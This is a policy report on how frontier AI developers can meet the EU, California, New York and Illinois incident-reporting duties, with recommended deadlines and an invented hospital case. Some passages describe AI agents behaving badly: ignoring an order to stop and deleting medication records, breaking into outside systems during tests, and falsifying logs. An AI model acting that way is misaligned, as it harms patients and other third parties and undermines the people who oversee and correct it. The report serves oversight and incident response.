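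The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends building on the staff and procedures a company already has for other incidents. An on-call security manager could therefore serve as incident lead. The brief also separates reporting an incident from responding to it, so the engineer trying to stop the agent should not also draft the reports.

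### The steps and their time limits

The time limits in this table are recommendations, not legal requirements, and are meant to leave time for mistakes before the legal deadlines. Hour 0 is when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first sees the relevant facts. Starting the count then protects the company if an authority later decides that a legal deadline began running at an early point.

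| Step | Recommended limit | Legal requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and log | Hour 1 | The Code's duty to track serious incidents |
| Record who knew what and when | From the first log entry | The triggers in all three laws, and the states' good-faith exemption |
| Check for imminent danger | Hour 2, with any call to an authority by hour 4 | The states' 24-hour disclosure |
| Preserve evidence | Hour 4 | The Code's root cause analysis and five-year retention rule |
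| Run the three severity tests | First answers by hour 24 | The EU and state definitions |
| Decide and record the reasons | Hour 30 for a possible infrastructure disruption, otherwise hour 42 | The states' "reasons" field, and proof of good faith |
| File | EU infrastructure disruption by hour 36, New York by hour 48, EU security breach by day 3, EU death by day 7, California and other EU harm by day 10 | The initial deadlines |
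| Update | Within 24 hours of learning an important new fact, and every three weeks for the EU | The Code's four-weekly reports |
| Correct | Within 24 hours of finding an error | The states' bans on misleading statements |
| Close | EU final report within 45 days of resolution | The Code's 60-day limit |

The limit for infrastructure is shorter than the one for New York because the Code's two-day period can be as short as about 48 hours. This happens if the company learns of the disruption just before midnight in Brussels. Filing by hour 36 leaves at least 12 hours before the deadline.

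**Detecting and recording.** The company should log odd events before anyone knows whether they matter, because the evidence that precedes a serious incident is scattered and easily overwritten, according to act legal. The first log entry should take two minutes and contain no legal label. It needs only what happened, when, who noticed and which model was involved.

Later entries should show how each person learned each fact. A useful entry might read, "14:05, network contractor saw a large transfer; 14:20, told the incident lead by phone." Staff should add entries rather than edit old ones. They should avoid writing that the company has "determined" something until the decision-maker has decided it, because a determination can start New York's deadline. Avoiding the word does not delay the reasonable-belief trigger.

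**Checking for danger.** The lead should ask whether anyone is still at risk and who can reach them fastest. Nobody should wait for the lawyers to classify the event first, because a warning could then come too late to help. The lead should repeat the check at least every 12 hours, and whenever the facts change.

To preserve evidence, the engineer should suspend automatic deletion and copy the transcripts, the model version, and the agent's instructions and permissions. If people are in danger, the engineer should stop the agent first, even if that destroys some of the evidence. Otherwise, a team should copy a damaged server before rebuilding it.

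**Testing and deciding.** Each lawyer should answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and name the missing fact that would settle an unclear case. The decision-maker can then file, decline to file, or wait for that fact until a stated hour. Without that time limit, the company could end up not filing even though nobody decided against it. If doubt remains when the time is up, the company can compare the consequences of a needless report and a missed one. It should also record any disagreement, especially if a safety researcher thinks the company should report and the decision-maker does not.

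The Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root cause analysis lead to premature, unreliable reports. The three duties avoid this problem because an initial report can leave the cause open, and updates can add facts later. A correction, which withdraws an incorrect statement, should go to every authority that received the mistake and to the readers of any blog post that repeated it.

The lead should close a case only after someone has checked that each promised fix works. Records of near misses should stay easy to find.

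### How concerns reach the incident lead

These limits don't help if a warning sits in an inbox for three days. A company needs ways for employees, customers and outside evaluators to send warnings to the same on-call person.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The emergency system suits a 72-hour deadline best. But an employee who fears a manager's reaction may report even an urgent incident through the anonymous channel, so someone should check it every day.

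SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who manage catastrophic risk, as METR explains, and protects employees based in California who report such risks. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list SB 53's whistleblower provisions among the remaining differences from New York's law. A company with offices in both states should promise everyone the same protection, since an engineer in Manhattan is just as likely to be the first to notice a warning sign.

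The Code requires signatories to publicise their reporting channels to users and to businesses that deploy their models. An email address is enough for most complaints, but customers that run essential services should have a telephone number that someone answers at night. A power company, for example, may need to report an agent that will not stop. Support staff also need a short list of facts they must pass on within 30 minutes, such as an injury, an intrusion or an agent that ignores an order to stop.

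We recommend that contracts require outside evaluators to call the developer within two hours of noticing unexpected access to an outside system. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking test, after the evaluation company Irregular misconfigured the test and left internet access open. In a case like this, the evaluator may be the first to see the intrusion, and a court could later treat its knowledge as the developer's.

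The contract should also say who keeps the logs. Anthropic's external evaluators use settings, where available, that prevent Anthropic from storing the content of their tests. This protects the evaluator's confidential methods, but it may leave the developer with no transcript of an incident. The evaluator should therefore keep its own copy and give it to the developer when an incident occurs.

### What developers have published

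Large frontier developers must publish how they handle critical safety incidents, but the five companies below do so in very different detail.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its compliance document for SB 53 and other rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework includes channels for identifying "AI Events" and a step to determine whether an event is a "Serious AI Incident", a "Critical Safety Incident" or both. Staff notify an AI Incident Commander, assemble a response team with relevant experts, and report within the statutory deadlines. This process resembles the design that uses one record but makes each legal decision separately.

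OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with broad definitions meant for operational decisions. After identifying an incident, staff analyse separately whether any law requires a report. OpenAI also has a cybersecurity plan that may cover some reportable events. An agent that breaks into a server could fall under both plans, so the company needs a rule for which team takes charge.

OpenAI's framework commits it to meeting the required deadlines but sets no internal time limits, names no incident roles and does not mention New York. It also describes gathering information for a report from "the investigation and remediation phase". An employee who took that literally might wait more than 72 hours for an investigation to finish. The *AI Safety Index* records OpenAI as having no written requirement to notify any external body, but that entry rests on a survey answer and is misleading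 given the framework's commitment.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) assigns "risk owners" and lists the ways they may learn of an incident, including public comments on the social network X. The company may revoke accounts, shut down a system and review the event afterwards. When the law requires a report, xAI promises to give authorities "a copy of the incident report" on time. A single document would keep the facts consistent but would not answer the different legal questions on each form. The framework does not say who decides whether to report, and it sets no internal deadlines.

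Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to a global response programme and to reporting critical incidents "as appropriate". That phrase suggests more discretion than SB 53 allows. Meta is also developing a protocol for employees to report dangers anonymously, with all reports going to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. It plans to update employees on what happens to their reports.

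Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions incident reporting only in passing, as something the company learns from after releasing a model. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not describe them. Google also aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That notice would concern a dangerous capability, which Google might find without any incident, so it cannot replace an incident procedure.

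Companies have a good reason to publish few details, because their frameworks bind them. A company that published a four-hour limit for a phone call could break the law by making the call in the fifth hour. But without details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's process works. A reasonable compromise is to publish the roles and the order of the steps, keep the hourly limits internal, and show them to outside auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, although METR explains that these will check whether a company follows its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

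Smaller developers can start from a sample framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and dates from August 2025, before California passed SB 53, so they would have to add the state duties.

### A disrupted hospital network

In this invented case, a developer in San Francisco has signed the Code, and its model exceeds every computing threshold. A technology contractor uses an agent built on the model to maintain the network of a hospital in Albany, New York. All times are San Francisco time, and the case leaves out Illinois.

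| Time in March 2027 | What the company learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2, 08:10 | The contractor phones. The hospital's nurse-call system and medication records are down, and the agent kept working after a technician told it to stop. A patient has broken a hip, and nurses suspect that a bed alarm failed. | The incident lead opens a case. This is hour 0. |
| Tuesday 2, 08:25 | The agent still has access to the network. | The security engineer cuts off its access and suspends the deletion of logs. |
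| Tuesday 2, 08:50 | Other patients cannot call a nurse. | The lead phones the Albany police and the hospital's emergency coordinator. |
| Tuesday 2, 15:00 | The nurse-call system works again. The contractor cannot find a working backup of the medication records. | The lead updates the police. All three lawyers answer "unclear". |
| Wednesday 3, 11:00 | The technician had run a script with the agent's login, so nobody knows which of them deleted the records. | The decision-maker decides to report to the AI Office. |
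| Wednesday 3, 14:00 | Nothing new. | The company files its initial EU report, at hour 30. |
| Wednesday 3, 20:00 | The engineer traces the deletion to the agent, after the order to stop. The hospital needs a week to review the fall. | The decision-maker decides to report to New York and to wait in California until Friday 12 March. |
| Thursday 4, 07:00 | A second engineer confirms the finding. | The company reports to the DFS office, at hour 47, and sends the AI Office an update on the agent's role. |
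| Thursday 4, 13:00 | The contractor finds a backup and restores the records. | The company updates both offices. |
| Wednesday 10, 13:00 | The hospital finds that the patient fell at 05:05 on 2 March, 25 minutes before the agent's first command. | The decision-maker concludes that no law requires a report and decides not to file in California. |
| Thursday 11, 09:00 | Nothing new. | The company corrects its reports to the AI Office and the DFS office, and tells the police and the contractor. |
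| Thursday 25 | Tests show that the agent now obeys orders to stop. | The lead closes the internal case and keeps it as a near miss. |

Calling the police was the easiest decision. It was unclear whether the law required it, because nobody had yet connected the fall to the agent. But patients had no way to call a nurse, and a needless call to the police would have wasted only a few minutes.

It was harder to decide whether the EU required a report. The directive that defines critical infrastructure concerns services in Europe, so the developer could argue that it doesn't cover a hospital in Albany. No one knew whether the loss of the records was irreversible, either. The two-day period would end at midnight on Thursday in Brussels (15:00 in San Francisco), and the company decided that missing a required report would be much worse than filing an unnecessary one.

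The contractor found the backup two hours before that deadline. If the company had waited until then, it could have dropped the infrastructure category and used the 15-day deadline for suspected harm to health. The hospital would have settled that question in that time, and the company would not have needed to file an EU report. But nobody knew on Wednesday that a backup existed, so filing was still the better decision.

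The New York report raised the questions of whether the company had "lost control" of a model that ignored a customer's order to stop, and whether a nurse's suspicion about the fall could support a reasonable belief. A developer could argue that it needed medical evidence first. The argument for filing was stronger, because the logs showed the agent disobeying, the outage could have silenced a bed alarm, and the hospital would not answer until several days after New York's Friday morning deadline.

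In the "reasons" field, the company wrote that the agent had continued for six minutes after an order to stop, and that nurses suspected a link between the outage and a patient's fall, though nobody had confirmed it. All of this was still true after the hospital finished its review.

The company had until Wednesday 17 March to report to California. Waiting until 12 March gave the hospital time to finish and still left five days to file. If New York had shared its report with California in the meantime, California officials might have asked why they had not received one, and the company could have used its dated decision note to explain.

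The correction had to withdraw the report of a suspected injury without suggesting that nothing had gone wrong. The company wrote that the fall had happened before the agent's first command and that it no longer believed a critical safety incident had occurred. It also repeated that the agent had deleted the records and ignored an order. In the version for the AI Office, it explained why it no longer considered the event a serious incident. The Code does not describe how to withdraw a report, so the company asked the office whether it needed to do anything further. Until the office answered, the company kept 31 March in the calendar as the date of its next four-weekly report.

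The other designs would have handled this case worse. Under the strictest rule, the company would also have reported to California and then had to correct that report. With separate teams, the EU team would have reported that nobody knew who had deleted the records, and 17 hours later the New York team would have reported that the agent had deleted them. The EU team might not have learned of the difference until an official asked about it.

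### Rehearsing before New York's law takes effect

New York's law takes effect on a public holiday, when many decision-makers will be away. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to test their escalation procedures and get to know outside contacts before an incident. A developer that starts in early December has time for three exercises:

- *A phone test, by 11 December.* Someone calls the customer line at 02:00, pretending to be a hospital technician whose agent will not stop. The company measures how long the message takes to reach the incident lead. More than an hour is a failure.
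- *A full simulation, in the week of 14 December.* The team works through the hospital case, with ten minutes standing for two hours, so that 72 hours take six. The organiser reveals one fact at a time and makes the decision-maker unreachable at hour 40.
- *A drafting test, in the week of 21 December.* The lawyers write their reports from the same record. A colleague who has not seen the case then compares them and marks every factual difference that the dates do not explain.

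At least one exercise should include a false alarm, because a team that practises only with real incidents learns to file every time. The company should mark every practice document clearly and keep it off the authorities' portals. It should also ask the DFS office now how to submit a report at night or on a holiday, because the team can't learn this from an internal exercise.

The company then has to fix the problems that the exercises reveal. If a warning took nine hours to reach the lead in December and takes nine hours again in February, the record of the December exercise will show that the company knew about the delay.

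## Legal routes to a single report

A good internal process makes it easier to report one incident several times, but only governments can remove the need to do so. The California and New York laws each have a clause that would let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. No developer can use either clause yet, because there is no suitable federal rule.

### California's federal alternative

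California's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, in the text on Counsel Stack. It allows Cal OES to adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must meet two conditions:

- Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

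The federal rule does not have to require any reports to California. Cal OES "may" designate a rule that meets both conditions, so it can also decline.

The statute does not define "substantially equivalent", and a federal rule could easily be stricter in one way and looser in another. Suppose it gave developers 24 hours to report but covered only incidents in which somebody died. The deadline would be much shorter than California's 15 days, but developers would no longer have to report a model that deceived them. Cal OES should refuse to designate such a rule, because it drops a category of incident.

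To use a designated rule, a developer must declare its intent to Cal OES. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and any failure to meet that rule violates California law. This matters most for voluntary guidance, which is not binding under federal law. Suppose a federal agency published guidance with a five-day deadline and Cal OES designated it. A developer that had made the declaration and reported on the ninth day would have broken state law, even though California's ordinary 15-day deadline had not passed.

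The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration weakened it. The statute has no transition period for incidents already under way. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March and the designation ended on 10 March, before the developer had reported it, the safest course would be to file with Cal OES by 16 March.

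### New York's version

New York's conditions are nearly word for word the same. Subdivision 9 of New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the DFS office a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authority, so the developer still writes only one report.

California would receive a federal report only if somebody passed it on. That could leave gaps in Cal OES's annual summary, which covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed.

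Neither clause covers the regular summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers send the states. New York's clause exempts a developer only from the incident-reporting duty in subdivision 3. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the DFS office may add reporting requirements by rule. If it does, a developer on the federal route might have to meet those too.

### Illinois adds a third version

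Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same severity test as the other two states' laws. Its 72-hour deadline starts only when there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline can also start from a formal determination, but Illinois has no such trigger, so a developer cannot argue that it was entitled to wait for one. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, whereas New York's Attorney General receives a report only if the DFS office passes it on.

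Developers should be ready to report incidents under the Illinois act from January 2027, because the act's 2028 start date applies only to safety frameworks and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be misread as saying that incident reporting also starts in 2028.

Illinois also has its own federal alternative, which differs from the other two in several ways:

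| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Compulsory, on the agency's website |
| Extra condition | None | None | The federal rule must require independent audits |
| What it can replace | The reporting section | The incident-reporting duty | The whole act |
| Copy to the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| If the federal rule no longer qualifies | Cal OES must revoke the regulation | The DFS office must revoke the regulation | The agency must update its guidance |

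The agency's duty to designate a federal rule has little effect while no rule qualifies. The audit condition also makes Illinois the hardest of the three states to satisfy. To replace all three state reports, a federal rule would need to cover every category of critical safety incident, match the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, and require audits. A rule with a ten-day deadline could replace the report in California but not in the other two states.

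Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 8 March 2027, a developer learns that a research agent has been falsifying its logs, and its lawyers agree that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the present laws, the developer must report to New York's DFS office and both Illinois authorities by 10:00 on Thursday 11 March, and to Cal OES by Tuesday 23 March. If all three states had designated the same federal rule, it would make two deliveries instead of four, sending one report to the federal authority and a copy to New York.

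Replacing the state reports with a single federal report would reduce the developer's work only modestly, because the state reports are short and nearly identical. Most of the work is finding out what happened and deciding whether it qualifies as a reportable incident, which the developer would also have to do for a federal report.

### Whether anyone has designated a rule

After New York's law was finalized, the law firm Davis Polk wrote that no federal standard existed for reporting these incidents. In July, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) still treated a qualifying federal framework as hypothetical. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to the state's own portal and mentions no alternative. No state appears to have designated a rule since.

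President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. But reviewing a model is different from receiving a report that something has gone wrong with it, so the order would not satisfy any of the three states.

California and New York do not recognise each other's reports either, because their clauses cover only federal rules. For the same reason, a report to the EU's AI Office does not meet either state's requirement. The EU has no equivalent clause for model providers. Article 73 of the AI Act does narrow the reporting duty for some high-risk systems, but only those whose providers already report under similar EU rules.

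### A common form

The three states could remove some duplication without new legislation. Each state's office designs its own reporting mechanism and must ask for the same four things, so the offices could agree on one form. A developer could then write its New York report and send the same document to the other two states, as long as it met each deadline and corrected every copy if the facts changed.

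Including the EU would be harder because the AI Office wants much more detail. A joint form could begin with a shared section on the dates, the model and the events, followed by separate questions from each authority. The developer would still write the longer EU answers but would state the basic facts only once.

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, is a possible starting point. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and the AI system involved. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on high-risk systems to align with the framework. If authorities used the same categories of harm, analysts could compare incidents across borders. But the framework is voluntary and does not set who must report, to whom or by when, so it cannot reduce the number of reports a developer must file.

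### A shared portal

A shared portal would let a developer enter the facts once and choose which authorities receive them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point of this kind, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would take reports under EU rules on network security, data protection, financial firms' digital resilience, electronic identity and the resilience of critical services.

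The entry point would not cover serious incident reports under the AI Act. If an agent broke into a company's servers and copied customers' names, its developer might send a data-breach notice through the entry point, but would still have to send its serious incident report to the AI Office separately. The entry point and the 96-hour deadline for data breaches are part of the same package, which was still a proposal in August 2026.

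Adding the AI Act to the portal would help model providers only a little, because they already have one main recipient in the EU. It would help most when they must also inform a national authority, since the portal could identify the right one.

A shared portal also creates a security problem, because the EU's final reports are so detailed. If one system held every developer's reports, a single intrusion could expose working attacks on the most capable models. The portal would be safer if it forwarded reports and then deleted them, leaving each authority to protect its own copies.

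### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one authority would accept a report made to another as if the developer had filed it with both. The states' legislatures would have to change their laws to allow this. The easiest change would be for California to accept New York's reports, because the two states define a critical safety incident the same way and ask the same questions, and New York's deadline is shorter. California's legislature could do this by extending subdivision (h) to the laws of other states.

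The reverse would not work, because a report that reached California on the fifteenth day would be 12 days late in New York.

Recognition between the states and the EU would be harder still, because their severity tests differ. A report to the AI Office about a death and a loss of control could contain everything California needs. But if a model deceived its developer without harming anyone or breaching security, the EU would require no report, so California would have no EU report to accept in place of its own. The developer would still have to check each event against both laws.

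Covering every pair of states would also take many more agreements as states join, from three agreements for three states to 66 for twelve. Under a federal standard, each state has to make only one designation, which is a good reason for the states to have chosen that route.

### Federal preemption

Congress could instead override the states' reporting duties entirely, which is called preemption. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Unlike the equivalence clauses, preemption does not require the states' consent.

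Two drafts in Congress in 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

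Neither draft appears to have become law. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Developers can therefore expect the state laws' duties to start on time.

The president has less power to remove them. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, calls for possible lawsuits against states over AI laws it describes as "the most onerous and excessive," as quoted by Davis Polk. But an order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would probably face a lawsuit over whether a communications regulator has authority over AI models.

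If Congress preempts the state laws and creates a federal reporting duty, developers could be left with one report in the United States and one in the EU. Without a federal duty, preemption would end the state reports and put nothing in their place. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A preemption law with no reporting duty would give up much of that transparency.

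The reach of federal pre-emption would also depend on the bill's wording. The June draft covered state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That phrase clearly fits an agent that deceives its developer during research, but a state could argue that it does not fit a death caused by a released model. Until a court settled the question, a cautious developer would keep filing. It would also need to maintain its reporting process, because the state duties could return after three years.

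### Proposals that would create new differences

While Congress considers replacing the state laws, others want to expand them. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

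This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well and requires no injury. The word "could" might also extend it to some failed attempts. But it excludes theft of the developer's own model weights, because the victim must be a third party. It also would not cover an agent that took over a public website without reaching anything confidential.

OpenAI wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, in addition to reporting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That concern applies mainly to the monitoring and security requirements, which can be expensive, whereas reporting a break-in that a company already knows about costs little.

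If California made these break-ins reportable, its law would move closer to the EU's and further from New York's and Illinois's. A developer whose agent copied a stranger's source code would probably have to report it to the EU and California, but not to New York. Today, the developer would probably have to report it only to the EU. New York and Illinois might copy California's amendment, since both adopted its severity test within ten months of SB 53 becoming law.

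On 18 November, California's government released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes these as recommendations, so developers' duties have not changed.

The shutdown power would make California's 15-day deadline harder to justify, because officials cannot stop a dangerous model in time if they first hear about it two weeks later. The 24-hour emergency warning may go only to a local police department, so California would probably need a faster report to its own officials. A deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief would remove a difference with New York and Illinois, while any other deadline would add one.

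Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy, which is a reason to let the states try different rules for a while. If California received reports of harmless break-ins and New York did not, Congress could see whether the extra reports led to useful warnings.

### What happened with cyber incidents

The United States has already tried to simplify incident reporting in cybersecurity. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires organisations that run essential services to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports go to one agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must share them with other agencies.

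The act also created a council of federal agencies to reduce duplication. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security published the council's finding that 22 agencies already ran 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form, and suggested studying a shared portal. People now propose much the same ideas for AI.

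Progress has been slow. The council could recommend changes but not impose them. New requirements kept appearing while it worked, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day disclosure rule for listed companies, adopted in July 2023. CISA did not publish its draft rule until April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations. It then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the act passed.

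The 2022 act has an equivalence clause too. An organisation does not have to report to CISA if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But the exemption applies only if the two agencies have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. The AI clauses in California and Illinois have no such requirement, so a designation under them could leave the state without any reports.

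AI incident reporting should be easier to harmonise than cyber incident reporting in some respects. There are four regimes instead of 45 requirements, few companies have to report, and the three states already agree on which events count, which is among the hardest parts of harmonisation. But Congress has authority over all 22 cyber agencies, while nobody has authority over both the AI Office and the states. A single transatlantic report is unlikely soon, given that Congress could not simplify reporting to its own agencies in four years.

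### One channel or several authorities

The strongest practical reason for one channel is that few officials have the expertise to read an agent's transcripts and judge whether it was hiding something. Several small offices would each have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can. A single office could build a better team and ask the developer one set of questions. It would also receive every correction, so no other government would be left with an outdated account.

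The case for several authorities is that a single office may have too few staff, overlook a report or come under political pressure, and nobody else would then know about the incident. In his announcement, Newsom accuses the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies themselves, and a state that believes this has good reason not to rely on a federal office to forward reports.

The authorities also do different jobs. Cal OES coordinates emergency responses, Illinois's Attorney General can sue, and the AI Office can order corrective measures. A copy that arrives a week late may still be useful in a lawsuit, but it is too late to help protect a hospital.

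New York's copying rule has most of the advantages of both approaches. The developer writes one report and sends it to two offices at once, so neither office depends on the other. California and Illinois could add the same rule to their clauses with almost no added burden on developers. But every recipient would see everything in the report. If a federal form required a full root cause analysis, the DFS office would receive that too and could pass it to New York's Attorney General.
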